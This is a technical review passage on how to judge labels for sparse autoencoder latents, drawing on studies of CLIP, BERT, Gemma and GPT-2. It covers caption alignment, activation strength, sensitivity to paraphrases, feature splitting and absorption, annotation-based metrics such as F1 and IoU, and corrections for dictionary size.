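An SAE trained on images may handle captions badly, in which case the captions that activate a latent most are weak evidence of what it represents. Zaigrajew and colleagues measured this for whole SAEs with CKNNA, a score that is higher when near neighbours in CLIP's space are also near neighbours in the SAE's latents. The table gives CKNNA and the share of variance that the reconstruction misses for SAEs with 6,144 latents.

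| SAE | CKNNA, images | CKNNA, captions | Variance missed, images | Variance missed, captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, λ = 0.003 | 0.781 | 0.744 | 0.4% | 4.1% |
| TopK, k = 64 | 0.762 | 0.025 | 17.2% | 76.0% |
| TopK, k = 256 | 0.874 | 0.088 | 1.1% | 36.6% |
| Matryoshka (RW) | 0.809 | 0.775 | 0.7% | 6.0% |
| Matryoshka (UW) | 0.848 | 0.790 | 0.2% | 2.6% |

On images, the TopK SAE with k = 64 scores almost as well as Matryoshka (RW). On captions, its score is close to zero, so captions with similar CLIP vectors don't get similar latents. Captions are therefore a poor check on the names in this SAE, although it had more names that passed every filter than any other SAE.

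Part of the collapse may come from how the evaluation ran the SAE. With k = 64, only 64 latents should fire, but the reported sparsity on images implies that about 307 do. The evaluation therefore seems to have used only the ReLU, without the TopK rule. On captions the implied number rises to about 1,750, or 28 percent of all latents, which would make any comparison of neighbours much noisier. Zaigrajew and colleagues do not discuss this.

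TopK SAEs do sometimes work on captions. On CLIP ViT-B/16, a smaller version of CLIP, a TopK SAE with k = 256 and 4,096 latents kept a CKNNA of 0.759, while a ReLU SAE fell to 0.129. One therefore has to measure each SAE's alignment before relying on its captions, but CKNNA describes the SAE as a whole, and individual latents may do better or worse.

### Another dataset can suggest another label

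The examples that activate a feature most strongly depend on the dataset. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) showed that this can mislead people interpreting neurons in the last layer of BERT, a language model from Google. For neuron 221, the top sentences from a set of Quora questions were about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from a set of Wikipedia passages were about events and began with a date. Those from a set of novels described characters taking out objects such as a document, a business card and a walkie-talkie. Each list alone suggests a clear label, but the three labels are unrelated.

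The team then tested how common this is. Two annotators read sets of ten sentences and noted any pattern they saw, without knowing whether the sentences were top-ranked or randomly drawn. Both found a pattern in 80 percent of the top-ranked sets for neurons, 82 percent of those for random directions in BERT's activation space, and 14 percent of the sets of randomly drawn sentences. Each neuron showed about 2.5 distinct patterns across four datasets.

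Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to the geometry of the activations. BERT places similar sentences near each other, so the sentences furthest along any direction are likely to be close together and have something in common. The four datasets also occupy different regions of the space, so the top sentences for the same direction come from a different cluster in each dataset. Some of the patterns may also be annotators' mistakes. A consistent theme among the top examples is therefore weak evidence that the model uses the direction to represent that theme.

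They advise using several datasets. The CLIP latents partly meet this standard because ImageNet and CC3M differ in content and kind, so a coincidence of geometry would have to produce the same theme in both to mislead. Zaigrajew and colleagues used the latents "bearded", "blondes" and "glasses" to study a gender classifier trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. They also looked at the top CelebA images for each of these latents, which tests the label on the data it is used on.

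### Weaker activations

The top examples are also a tiny fraction of the inputs that activate a latent. In the Matryoshka (RW) SAE, the average latent fires on about 17 percent of ImageNet's 1.28 million training images, or roughly 220,000, so the top ten are about one in 22,000 of the images that activate it.

Templeton and colleagues took about 1,000 inputs that activated the Golden Gate Bridge latent, at all levels of strength, and had the model Claude 3 Opus rate how well each one fitted the label. They did the same for three more latents. The inputs that activated each latent most strongly all fitted its label well. Inputs that activated the bridge latent more weakly also included other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions. The team had picked these four latents because they were straightforward to interpret, so the result does not describe a typical latent.

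*Scaling Monosemanticity* presents the bridge latent as a success, but a LessWrong post, *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, points out that in the same ratings, the median text on which the latent is active is rated "irrelevant" to the bridge. The post accepts the label at very high activations but objects to applying it to the whole latent. It also criticises Anthropic for sampling the displayed examples from bands of equal width in activation strength. Weak activations far outnumber strong ones, so this method greatly overrepresents the strong ones. The post suggests printing each band's share of all activations beside it.

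According to one reply in the discussion, each input should be weighted by its activation, because removing weak activations harms the model's predictions less than removing strong ones. Suppose a latent fires with strength 10 on 100 texts about the bridge and 0.5 on 900 texts about other things. Its specificity is 10 percent if every text counts equally, but 1,000 / (1,000 + 450), or 69 percent, if texts are weighted by activation. However, according to the same reply, weak activations still affect the model, and later parts of the network may use them for something the label does not cover.

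Zaigrajew and colleagues attribute low activations in CLIP's SAEs to reconstruction rather than meaning. That may be right, but it is an assumption, and it allows any weakly activating counterexample to a label to be dismissed. It is safer to state the activation range over which a label holds. Treating everything below some level as noise is also risky because the change can be abrupt. In their Distill article, Goh and colleagues credit Nick Cammarata, who labelled more than 1,500 images, with discovering that some CLIP neurons behave in distinctly different ways at medium and strong activations.

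Very strong activations do not guarantee a clear concept. On ImageNet's validation images, Zaigrajew and colleagues found 21 activations above 15 in the Matryoshka (RW) SAE, but only 8 came from latents with an accepted name. In the TopK SAE with k = 32, only 6 of 113 did. They suggest that latents in very sparse SAEs may learn complex combinations that no single word describes.

### Inputs that a latent misses

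Tian and colleagues looked for examples of a concept that don't activate its latent by generating new texts, without first labeling the latent. For each latent, they collected 15 texts that activate it, ten from the top of the ranking and five drawn at random, favoring texts with stronger activations. They then asked the language model GPT-4.1-mini to write ten similar texts. The latent's sensitivity is the share of these new texts that activate it.

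They applied this to an SAE with about a million latents, trained on Gemma-2-2B. Of the latents they could test, 1,347 scored at least 0.9 out of 1 on a standard automated measure of interpretability. But 82 of these fired on at most half of the new texts, and 23 on at most a fifth. These latents would probably pass an inspection of their top examples.

Poor imitation by GPT-4.1-mini does little to explain why some of its new texts failed to activate a latent. Human annotators compared these failed texts, along with genuine activating texts, to the latent's real examples without knowing which kind they were judging. They rated 79 percent of the failed texts and 83 percent of the genuine ones "indistinguishable" from the examples.

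About 6 percent of the interpretable latents had this weakness, but the team had excluded latents that fired too rarely and latents that often failed to fire on shortened versions of their own examples. These two filters removed 79 percent of the latents in SAEs of this width. Average sensitivity also fell as dictionaries grew, from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 with a million.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used paraphrases instead in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*. They had GPT-4o paraphrase each text, discarded paraphrases that changed the meaning, and counted how often a latent that fired on the original also fired on the paraphrase. They tested TopK SAEs on a middle layer of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and looked separately at rare latents, which fire on 0.5 to 5 percent of activation vectors.

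They trained SAEs with every combination of three dictionary sizes and three values of k. Sensitivity for rare latents depended mainly on k:

| | Smallest | Middle | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 32, 64, 128 | 0.645 | 0.591 | 0.497 |
| 3,072, 6,144, 12,288 latents | 0.575 | 0.589 | 0.570 |

Reconstruction improved as k grew, so an SAE that looks better by its training measure can have less dependable latents.

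Huang and colleagues attribute this to the cutoff in the TopK rule. Suppose that k = 3 and the four highest scores on a text are 5.0, 3.2, 2.1 and 2.0. Only the top three latents fire. If a paraphrase lowers the third score to 1.95 and doesn't change the others, the third latent stops firing, although its score has fallen by only 7 percent. A larger k lowers the cutoff to where scores are closer together, so such reversals become more common.

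The data fit this account. The team split cases of an active latent into eight equal groups by how far its score was above the cutoff. In the group closest to the cutoff, 94.1 percent of the latents became inactive on the paraphrase, compared with 0.6 percent in the group furthest above it. The average over all eight groups is 51 percent. A latent's highest-activating examples are usually those where it clears the cutoff by the widest margin, so they show it where a paraphrase is least likely to deactivate it.

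An extra training term, based on the same account, penalises the SAE when a latent that fires on a text does not stay above its nearest competitors on the paraphrase. On texts not used to choose the method, this term raised rare-latent sensitivity from 0.467 to 0.555, with almost no loss in reconstruction. It made no useful difference in a larger model, Gemma-2-9B.

The two studies disagree about the effect of letting more latents fire. Tian and colleagues found that it is associated with higher average sensitivity, while Huang and colleagues found that it lowers the sensitivity of rare latents. Competition between latents cannot fully explain the disagreement. The SAEs in Tian and colleagues' main experiment avoid competition by giving each latent its own threshold, but the same trend appeared in a wider comparison that included TopK SAEs. The two studies also measured sensitivity differently.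 Tian and colleagues averaged over all the latents they could test and checked whether each one fired on a new text. Huang and colleagues averaged a text's activations into one vector before applying the SAE, which had been trained on the activations of single tokens, so their figures may not hold for ordinary use.

A latent may also stop firing on a paraphrase because it represents a particular word or sentence structure that the paraphrase changed. In that case, a low score shows that a label based on meaning was wrong. Neither study covers images, and Zaigrajew and colleagues don't report the sensitivity of the "smile" latent, so we can't tell from its top examples how many smiling faces it misses.

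## Why some candidate concepts fail on inspection

Zaigrajew and colleagues show the highest-activating examples for two labels that their filters rejected. One is the character "6", which scores 0.40 with its best latent. The other is for latent 17006, whose closest words are "hl" (0.45), "hri" (0.44) and "hig" (0.43). Both labels are wrong, but the captions suggest that both latents are meaningful.

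### The "6" and "h" latents

Only three of the top eight captions for the feature labeled "6" contain a six. One ends in the digit, one mentions a 60th anniversary and one advertises homes at "sixty three 63". Zaigrajew and colleagues call the label invalid because the number six appears so inconsistently. However, "number" would fit all eight captions. Four of the others mention a 50th anniversary, a 75th anniversary, a 58th event and a wall with painted numbers. The last, about a blues artist, looks unrelated at first but places the performance on "the fifth day". "Ordinal number" may be a closer label, since five of the eight captions contain an ordinal.

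The captions for latent 17006 have no subject in common. They describe a rock band, an aircraft, a harbour, a drawing of a hen and a chocolate bar, among other things. But each contains at least one word that begins with "h", such as "hawk", "habitat" or "hill". Even if half of all captions contained such a word, eight random captions would all do so only once in 256 draws. Zaigrajew and colleagues read this as a broad "h" concept. Seven of the eight captions also contain a word beginning with "ha", so the pattern may be narrower than one letter. (The latent's number places it in the SAE with 24,576 latents, since the smaller ones don't go that high.)

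The two labels fail different filters, so each filter rejects an error that the other would let through. "6" misses the similarity threshold of 0.42 but passes the ratio test, because 0.40/0.17 is about 2.35. "hl" passes the threshold but fails the ratio test, because 0.45/0.44 is about 1.02. The two ratios are not strictly comparable, though, because 0.40 and 0.17 are scores for two latents compared with one word, while 0.45 and 0.44 are scores for two words compared with one latent.

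Applying either version of the test to both "6" and "hl" could change the outcome. If the test compares words, "6" must score twice as high as "5" or "seven" on the same latent. That is unlikely given the captions, so "6" would probably fail both filters. If the test compares latents, "hl" would pass every filter as long as no other latent scored 0.225 or more with it, and a meaningless fragment would be accepted as a concept. "6" failed the threshold because its score was slightly too low, not because the label was too narrow.

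### Bad labels and bad latents

A rejected label can mean that the latent represents no single concept, or that it represents one but the label describes it wrongly. An inspector can often tell which from the examples.

| What is wrong | What an inspector sees | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| The label is too narrow or too broad | The examples share a property, but the label fits only some of them or covers much that never appears | Try a more general or more specific word, then test inputs on which the two labels disagree |
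| The vocabulary lacks the right word | The theme is clear, but the label names something merely associated with it | Describe the theme by hand, add the description to the vocabulary and score it again |
| The latent responds to spelling | The examples share letters but no subject | Swap words for synonyms with different spellings |
| The latent responds to several unrelated things | The examples fall into groups, each with a clear theme | Look for a property common to all the groups; if there is none, give up the single label |
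| There is no visible pattern | The examples look like a random draw | Check that the latent fires at all, then look at other datasets and activation strengths |

Captions with numbers but no six would test the "6" label. For the "h" latent, one could replace "harbour" with "port" and "hawk" with "falcon". If the latent stops firing, the spelling mattered. Either latent may still be usable under a better label, like the bridge latents that were labelled "prague" and "lisbon" from a small vocabulary.

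Relabeling cannot fix a latent that responds to several unrelated things, because no label for it can be right. Zhang and colleagues point out that giving each concept its own latent requires at least as many latents as there are concepts. An SAE with fewer latents than the model has concepts must therefore leave some concepts out or have some share a latent.

A composite latent, which is easy to confuse with a polysemantic one, responds to several properties only when they occur together. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) cites a latent for "Einstein" that other researchers broke down into parts such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". The top examples of such a latent all fit its label, but they don't reveal that the SAE has stored a combination instead of its parts. According to *Tree SAE* (2026), a composite latent can reconstruct the activations equally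 well with fewer latents active, so training for sparsity favours it.

Checking whether a latent fires at all matters because a latent that never fires still has a decoder direction, so the matching procedure can give it a name. At the end of training, 335 of the 6,144 latents in the TopK SAE with k = 64 never fired, compared with 4 in the Matryoshka (RW) SAE.

### When a concept splits

Feature splitting can leave an inspector with two good latents for one concept. It typically happens when a larger or sparser SAE replaces one general latent with several specific ones. Zhang and colleagues describe this as several sets that hardly overlap and together cover the original set.

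Chanin and colleagues found the concept "starts with L" split between two latents in Gemma Scope, a collection of SAEs that Google DeepMind trained on its Gemma 2 models. In one SAE with about 16,000 latents, latent 7112 fires on tokens that begin with a lower-case "l", and latent 7657 fires on tokens that begin with a capital "L".

To detect splits, the team trained a simple classifier for each letter on the single most useful latent, then on the best two, and so on. They counted a split whenever an extra latent raised the F1 score by more than 0.03. For "L", the second latent raised it by about 0.08, and each later one added less than 0.01. For "N", every extra latent added less than 0.01. Any cutoff between 0.01 and 0.05 would have separated such cases well. Splits were more common in sparser SAEs.

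Chanin and colleagues don't regard splitting as a serious problem, because the pieces are easy to identify and a user may even prefer them. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) treats it as more serious. Its example is an SAE with separate latents for commas, full stops and question marks but none for punctuation in general, although the general category may be the one the model uses. Even if every label in such an SAE were correct, the list of concepts could still be misleading. The practical remedy is to test the pieces as a group.

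### When one latent absorbs another's cases

Feature absorption is harder to notice. A general latent fails to fire on some examples of its concept because a more specific latent fires on them instead. *Tree SAE* gives the example of a latent for female names that fires on "Mary" and "Jane" but not on "Lily", which has its own latent.

Chanin and colleagues found that latent 6510 on layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B seems to mean "starts with S". It classifies such tokens with an F1 score of 0.81, but it does not fire on "short". Latent 1085 in the same layer, which responds to variants of the word "short", fires instead.

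The team checked whether latent 1085 had taken over representing the letter "s" as well as the word. They trained a probe, a linear classifier that finds the direction in the model's activations that best separates tokens beginning with "s" from the rest. The decoder direction of latent 1085 has a cosine of only 0.12 with the probe direction, about a fifth of the figure for latent 6510. However, latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount along the probe direction.

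Researchers prompted the model to name the first letter of "short" and switched off one latent at a time. Switching off latent 1085 reduced the model's preference for the correct letter far more than switching off any other. When they first removed the "starts with S" component from latent 1085, switching off the latent no longer had a significant effect, so that component was supplying the letter.

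Absorption follows from the training objective. Suppose that f₁ is the direction for "starts with S" and f₂ the direction for "short". They are at right angles and have length 1, and f₂ never occurs without f₁. Chanin and colleagues describe the degree of absorption by a number δ between 0 and 1:

- Latent 1 reads f₁ − δf₂ from the activations and writes f₁ to the reconstruction.
- Latent 2 reads f₂ and writes f₂ + δf₁.

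On a token such as "sand", only f₁ is present. Latent 1 fires with strength 1 and latent 2 is silent, so the reconstruction is exact. On "short", latent 1 fires with strength 1 − δ and latent 2 with strength 1. The reconstruction is

(1 − δ)f₁ + (f₂ + δf₁) = f₁ + f₂,

which is exact for every δ. But the total activity on "short" is 2 − δ, so a penalty on activity is lowest at δ = 1, where latent 1 is silent. If 20 percent of tokens contain f₁ alone and 5 percent contain both, average activity falls from 0.30 without absorption to 0.25 with full absorption.

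This proof allows latent 2's decoder vector to be longer than 1, which many SAEs forbid, including those of Zaigrajew and colleagues. If that length were fixed at 1, latent 2 would have to fire with strength √2, and average activity would be about 0.27, still lower than without absorption.

Chanin and colleagues confirmed the effect by training SAEs on artificial data with the same frequencies. The SAE recovered all the features when they occurred independently, but learned the absorbed solution when one feature occurred only with another. An SAE with a variant of the TopK rule also learned the absorbed solution. It has no activity penalty, but it still benefits from absorption, which frees a place among the k active latents for something else.

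The general latent sometimes still fires weakly when the specific feature is present. When the strength of the general feature varied, its latent fired at 0.22 instead of 1.00 on an input that also contained the specific feature, and it stopped firing when the general feature weakened to 0.75. A weak activation can therefore come from a clear example of the concept, because another latent has mostly absorbed it.

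### How common absorption is

Chanin and colleagues measured absorption on first letters in hundreds of SAEs and found it in every one. They calculated the absorption rate over tokens whose first letter a probe identified correctly. The rate is the share of these tokens on which all the main latents for the letter are inactive and one other latent, partly aligned with the probe, dominates the effect on the model's answer. According to Shi and colleagues, the mean rates in this survey reach about 0.35 and rise with both dictionary size and sparsity. In the worst SAEs, a label such as "starts with S" would miss about a third of its cases because of absorption alone.

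The measured absorption rate is probably an underestimate, since it leaves out partial absorption and cases where several latents share the absorption. It also depends on the probe. Shi and colleagues note that the test compares latents with a direction learned from labelled examples, not with the model's own units, and that an SAE can disagree with the expected list of features and still describe the model correctly. If Gemma stores "short" as a single unit that includes its first letter, a latent that does the same is accurate, and we were wrong to expect the "starts with S" latent to fire on that word.

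*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) applied a more inclusive measure to SAEs of seven designs. It measures how much of the SAE's "starts with S" direction comes from latents other than the main ones, averaged over the tokens that the probe classifies correctly. It therefore counts partial and shared absorption. With the settings used, any other active latent that points even slightly in the probe's direction counts as absorbing, so accidental overlap can raise the score. The result is not directly comparable with the rate of Chanin and colleagues.

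Absorption worsened in every design as dictionaries grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, though only slightly in the Matryoshka SAE. Allowing more latents to fire reduced absorption. Automated interpretability scores generally improved over the same range of sizes, so a larger SAE can have latents that look easier to label but miss more of the cases their labels describe.

Measurements of absorption can be misleading. In the first version of the benchmark by Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), ReLU SAEs seemed to absorb less than newer designs. After the team improved the training, ReLU SAEs absorbed the most. The researchers believe the earlier ReLU SAEs seemed to absorb less because many of their latents never fired.

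The Matryoshka SAEs trained on CLIP may be less protected from absorption than those in *SAEBench*, because their design is different. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes the *SAEBench* design, which, like the one in CFM, trains the early latents to reconstruct the activations without the later ones. An early "punctuation" latent therefore has to represent commas too, because a later comma latent is missing from part of the training. Zaigrajew and colleagues, who trained the SAEs on CLIP, instead keep the k strongest latents for each input, whether early or late, so a specific latent can always replace a general one. They mention absorption as one possible reason why their decoder directions are not exactly at right angles, but they do not measure it.

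The similarity score would not reveal absorption either, because it uses only the decoder and the gap is in the encoder. In the calculation above, the general latent's decoder direction is f₁ no matter how many cases the latent misses. The "smile" latent could match its word just as well if another latent fired in its place on photographs of smiling babies. A sensitivity test could find such a gap, and the next step would be to see which other latents fire on the missed photographs.

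Preventing absorption can make a latent harder to name. For example, the nearest word to CFM's baked-potato latent was "Inspiron". If that latent had absorbed the general potato direction, its own direction would have been closer to "baked potato", but the general potato latent would have failed to fire on baked potatoes.

### Very strong activations without a name

If very sparse SAEs learn composites, fewer of their strongest activations should come from latents with an accepted name. Zaigrajew and colleagues counted activations above 15 in six SAEs, including the two mentioned earlier. CLIP's vectors have an average length of about 28 after rescaling, so each of these activations contributes a component more than half that length.

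| SAE with 6,144 latents | Activations above 15 | From latents with an accepted name | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, k = 32 | 113 | 6 | 5% |
| TopK, k = 64 | 18 | 0 | 0% |
| TopK, k = 128 | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| TopK, k = 256 | 12 | 8 | 67% |
| Matryoshka (RW) | 21 | 8 | 38% |
| Matryoshka (UW) | 22 | 7 | 32% |

The share is 5 percent for the sparsest TopK SAE and 38 percent for Matryoshka (RW), which is consistent with the idea that extreme sparsity produces composites. This doesn't favour the Matryoshka design itself, since the TopK SAE with k = 256 has the highest share. The counts are also very small. If the 21 activations were independent, a share of 8 in 21 would be compatible with a true rate of about 18 to 62 percent. They may not be independent, because one latent can account for several of them.

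In the SAE where 38 percent of the strongest activations come from latents with an accepted name, only 2.3 percent of all latents have one, so named latents are heavily overrepresented among the strongest activations. In the TopK SAE with k = 32, the figures are 5 and 3.5 percent, so a latent behind one of the strongest activations is only slightly more likely to have a name than a latent picked at random.

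None of this shows that the other 107 strong activations in that SAE come from composites. The latents behind them may have failed for any of the reasons in the earlier table, or because a near-duplicate spoiled the ratio test. Someone would have to look at the images to find out.

### Unnamed or meaningless

The same uncertainty applies to most of the dictionary. In the Matryoshka (RW) SAE, only 140 of 6,144 latents have an accepted name. About 1,050 latents fire on an average photograph, so at least 87 percent of them are unnamed.

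Some of the latents that failed must be meaningful. The "6" and "h" latents both failed, yet each has a pattern a reader can find in a minute. Other latents may respond to a texture or composition for which English has no single word. Zaigrajew and colleagues say that some latents do not correspond to simple concepts in their vocabulary, and suggest using language models to describe them.

But a missing word cannot explain every failure, since the lowest-scoring latents in the user study by Rao and colleagues also received low ratings for having any common theme. Finding a theme does not prove that a latent matches a real concept either, because people can also find themes in random directions in BERT. A failed label is not enough to call a latent meaningless. That takes further evidence, such as repeated failure to find any description that predicts when the latent fires on new inputs.

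## Comparing activations with human annotations

Some collections of images and texts have human annotations that mark where a concept is present. Researchers can compare these annotations with a latent's activations across the whole collection, including the inputs on which the latent does not fire. This gives another kind of similarity score. Because it compares two sets of inputs, it also works for models without a text encoder.

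### Precision, recall and two ways to combine them

For a given concept and latent, let TP be the number of images that show the concept and make the latent fire. FP is the number on which the latent fires without the concept, and FN the number that show the concept while the latent is silent. If the annotations count as the truth, then:

- **Precision** (specificity) = TP / (TP + FP).
- **Recall** (sensitivity) = TP / (TP + FN).
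- **F1** = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), the harmonic mean of precision and recall.
- **Intersection over union (IoU)** = TP / (TP + FP + FN), the size of the overlap divided by the size of the two sets combined.

Precision and recall swap if the activation is treated as the truth and the label as the prediction. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses this convention, so its "recall" is specificity. Below, specificity and sensitivity keep their earlier meanings. F1 and IoU are the same under both conventions, and they always rank labels in the same order because F1 = 2·IoU / (1 + IoU).

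Both scores depend on the threshold above which a latent counts as firing. In the Matryoshka (RW) SAE, the average latent is above zero on about 17 percent of ImageNet images. If such a latent fired on every image of a concept that appears in 1 percent of them, its F1 score would be only 2 / (1 + 17), or 0.11. Counting only the strongest 1 percent of activations could raise the score as high as 1.

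### Network Dissection and CLIP-Dissect

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) automated this comparison for the units of image classifiers. They assembled Broden, a dataset of images in which people had labeled objects, parts and materials pixel by pixel. For each unit, they marked the image regions where its activation was in the top 0.5 percent, then computed the intersection over union (IoU) between those regions and the regions labeled with each of 1,197 concepts. They counted a unit as a detector for a concept if the IoU exceeded 0.04.

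Two regions of equal size have an IoU of 0.04 when about 8 percent of each overlaps the other. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticises the 0.04 threshold as surprisingly low and unexplained, and adds that only about a quarter of the concepts matched any unit. Scores are low partly because the regions being compared can differ in size. If a concept covers 5 percent of the image area and the unit's marked region covers 0.5 percent, the IoU cannot exceed 0.1.

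The method did pass one important control. Bau and colleagues randomly rotated a layer's activations, which preserves all the information but replaces each unit with a mixture of units. The number of distinct concepts with a matching unit fell by 80 percent. In BERT, people reading top examples found patterns in random directions as often as in neurons. The models differ, but the two results suggest that annotations can separate meaningful directions from arbitrary ones when reading top examples cannot.

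*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) labels neurons without annotated images. It uses CLIP to measure how similar each image is to each word, then labels a neuron with the word whose similarities across the images best match the neuron's activations. Oikarinen and Weng tested this on the output neurons of a scene classifier, whose correct labels are the names of the scenes. With the same images and vocabulary, CLIP-Dissect found the right name for 58 percent of the neurons and Network Dissection for 44 percent. For an SAE trained on CLIP, however, the method would check the SAE's latents against similarity scores from CLIP itself.

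### Which scores can expose a wrong label

Oikarinen and colleagues use a unit that fires only on pets to show why the choice of score matters. The test images show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and the unit fires on the first three. This report adds the F1 column.

| Label | Specificity | Sensitivity | IoU | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
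| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.67 |

For a latent that fires on pets, the label "pet" has the same specificity as the overly broad "animal" and the same sensitivity as the overly narrow "dog" and "cat". IoU and F1 are highest for "pet" alone. The usual inspection of top examples measures only specificity, so the overly broad label "alcoholic" could pass inspection for a CLIP latent that "beer" describes better.

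The team turned this example into two tests. The missing-labels test deletes a random half of the correct concept's labels, which makes the concept too narrow. The extra-labels test adds labels to random inputs, about doubling their number, which makes the concept too broad. A sound score should fall in both tests, and the team required a drop of more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90 percent of units. They applied the tests to real units in eight settings across vision and language models, and to simulated units that match a concept perfectly.

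Five of the 18 metrics passed every test. The table gives the share of real units whose score fell, for those five metrics and some that failed. AUPRC is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall as the threshold varies. AUC is the chance that a random positive example ranks above a random negative one. Cosine similarity here compares the list of activations with the list of labels, not a decoder direction with a word.

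| Metric | Missing labels | Extra labels | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 98.7% | 0.0% | no |
| Sensitivity | 45.7% | 99.8% | no |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | no |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% | no |
| Correlation, half the sample from top activations | 87.8% | 60.3% | no |
| Correlation, whole dataset | 99.4% | 99.9% | yes |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | yes |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% | yes |
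| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | yes |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | yes |

Most of the failures come from rare concepts. Suppose a latent fires on exactly the images that show its concept, which are one in every thousand. Deleting half the concept's labels lowers accuracy only from 1 to 0.9995, because the label and the latent still agree on all the images without the concept. F1 falls to 0.67, however rare the concept is. Rare concepts matter especially for SAEs, because SAE training favours latents that seldom fire.

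Passing is a minimum requirement, so the team also compared the metrics on units whose meaning they knew, such as the output neurons of classifiers. They measured how consistently each metric ranked correct labels above incorrect ones, with 1 as a perfect result. Correlation scored 0.88, cosine similarity 0.87, AUPRC 0.84, F1 and IoU both 0.81, and specificity 0.67. F1 and IoU probably score somewhat lower because a yes-or-no threshold discards information. A weakness of cosine similarity is that it changes when a constant is added to every activation. Output neurons may differ from the hidden units and latents that researchers want to label.

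Many studies still measure only specificity because it requires judgements on just the few inputs that activate the latent, whereas F1 requires them for the whole sample. If a concept appears in 1 percent of images, an annotator has to look at about 10,000 to find 100 examples. Oversampling strong activations reduces the work, but Oikarinen and colleagues point out that the score then needs a correction for the uneven sampling.

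### Matching one concept to several latents

F1 for a single latent is too strict when the SAE has split a concept, as with the two Gemma latents for lower-case and capital "l". Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, therefore match each concept to a small group of latents. Their procedure, Fully-Binary Matching Pursuit (FBMP), treats a latent as firing whenever it is above zero:

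1. Put all the images that show the concept on a list of uncovered images, and start with an empty group.
2. Find the latent whose firing best matches the uncovered images.
3. Take the images on which it fires off the uncovered list.
4. Combine its firing with that of the group, counting the group as active if any member fires.
5. Compute the group's F1 score against the original annotations. If the new latent has not raised it, discard that latent and stop.
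6. Otherwise keep it and return to step 2, up to a maximum group size, normally three.

Suppose a concept is present in images 1 to 4 of 8. Latent A fires on images 1 and 2, and latent B on 3, 4 and 5. A's F1 score is 2·2 / (4 + 2), or 0.67, and B's is 2·2 / (4 + 3), or 0.57. FBMP picks A first, then B, which best matches the concept images that A misses, 3 and 4. Together the two latents fire on images 1 to 5, so the only error is image 5 and the F1 score rises to 2·4 / (4 + 5), or 0.89.

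The choice in step 2 need not use F1. Add a latent C that fires on images 1 to 7. Its F1 score is 0.73, higher than A's, so a search based on F1 would take C first. C covers every concept image, so nothing remains to match and the search ends at 0.73. Klotz and colleagues prefer a variant, F0.5, that gives precision more weight:

F0.5 = 1.25 · precision · recall / (0.25 · precision + recall)

By this measure A scores 0.83 and C scores 0.63, so the search starts with A and eventually reaches 0.89. Low recall matters little at the start because later latents can catch the examples the first one missed, but they can't remove its false positives.

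FBMP can reassemble a concept that an SAE has split into separate cases, but not one it has split into component properties, because step 4 counts a group as active when any of its latents fires. (The formula for the average score has "and" where it should have "or", apparently a misprint, since A and B never fire together and would score zero.) Klotz and colleagues motivate the method with the concept "striped belly", which an SAE might divide between a latent for stripes and another for bellies. A group that counts as active when either fires would also include striped wings and plain bellies. Recovering the concept would require both latents to fire, which is how Zhang and colleagues combine latents.

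A large group of latents is also weak evidence that the SAE has learned the concept. When Klotz and colleagues allowed up to 20 latents per concept in one SAE, half of the 312 bird attributes they tested needed no more than five. A few needed more than ten, and they suggest that the SAE had not properly learned those attributes.

### Correcting for dictionary size

A larger dictionary is more likely to contain a latent that matches a concept by chance. If four of eight images show a concept, and each latent fires on each image at random with probability one half, any one latent has a 1 in 256 chance of firing on exactly the right four. With 128 latents, there is a 39 percent chance that at least one does so, and with 4,096 it is practically certain. Perfect chance matches do not happen with thousands of images, but the best score in the dictionary still rises with the number of latents.

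A latent can also get a higher F1 score just because a concept is common. A latent that fires on every image scores 0.18 for a concept found in 10 percent of images and 0.67 for one found in half.

Klotz and colleagues correct for this by running the same matching on an SAE with random weights. They average the F1 scores over all annotated concepts and subtract the untrained SAE's average:

corrected score = average F1 of the trained SAE − average F1 of the untrained SAE

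The untrained average rose steadily between 128 and 4,096 latents on both of their datasets, so raw scores would have favoured large dictionaries regardless of what they had learned. Subtracting the untrained average also helps because the formula scores each group on the same images used to choose it, which inflates the scores of trained and untrained SAEs alike. Scoring on a separate set of images would be a cleaner fix, and Oikarinen and colleagues recommend this for evaluating labels in general.

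### Results on birds and everyday scenes

The team applied this to two image collections. CUB contains bird photographs annotated with 312 attributes, such as bill shape and crown colour. COCO contains everyday scenes annotated with 80 kinds of object. They trained SAEs with 128 to 4,096 latents on each collection's vectors from CLIP and from DINOv2, a model trained on images alone.

They compared four designs. BatchTopK applies the TopK limit to a whole batch of images, so some images can use more latents than others. JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold. The Matryoshka SAE here is the one with nested groups of latents, not the design of Zaigrajew and colleagues. All but JumpReLU allowed 32 active latents per image, either as a fixed limit or on average. The table shows how the corrected score changed with dictionary size.

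| SAE | CUB, CLIP | CUB, DINOv2 | COCO, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | peaks at 512, then falls | peaks at 512, then falls | stable or still improving at large sizes |
| Matryoshka | peaks at 256, then falls | peaks at 256, falls sharply, partly recovers | stable or still improving at large sizes |
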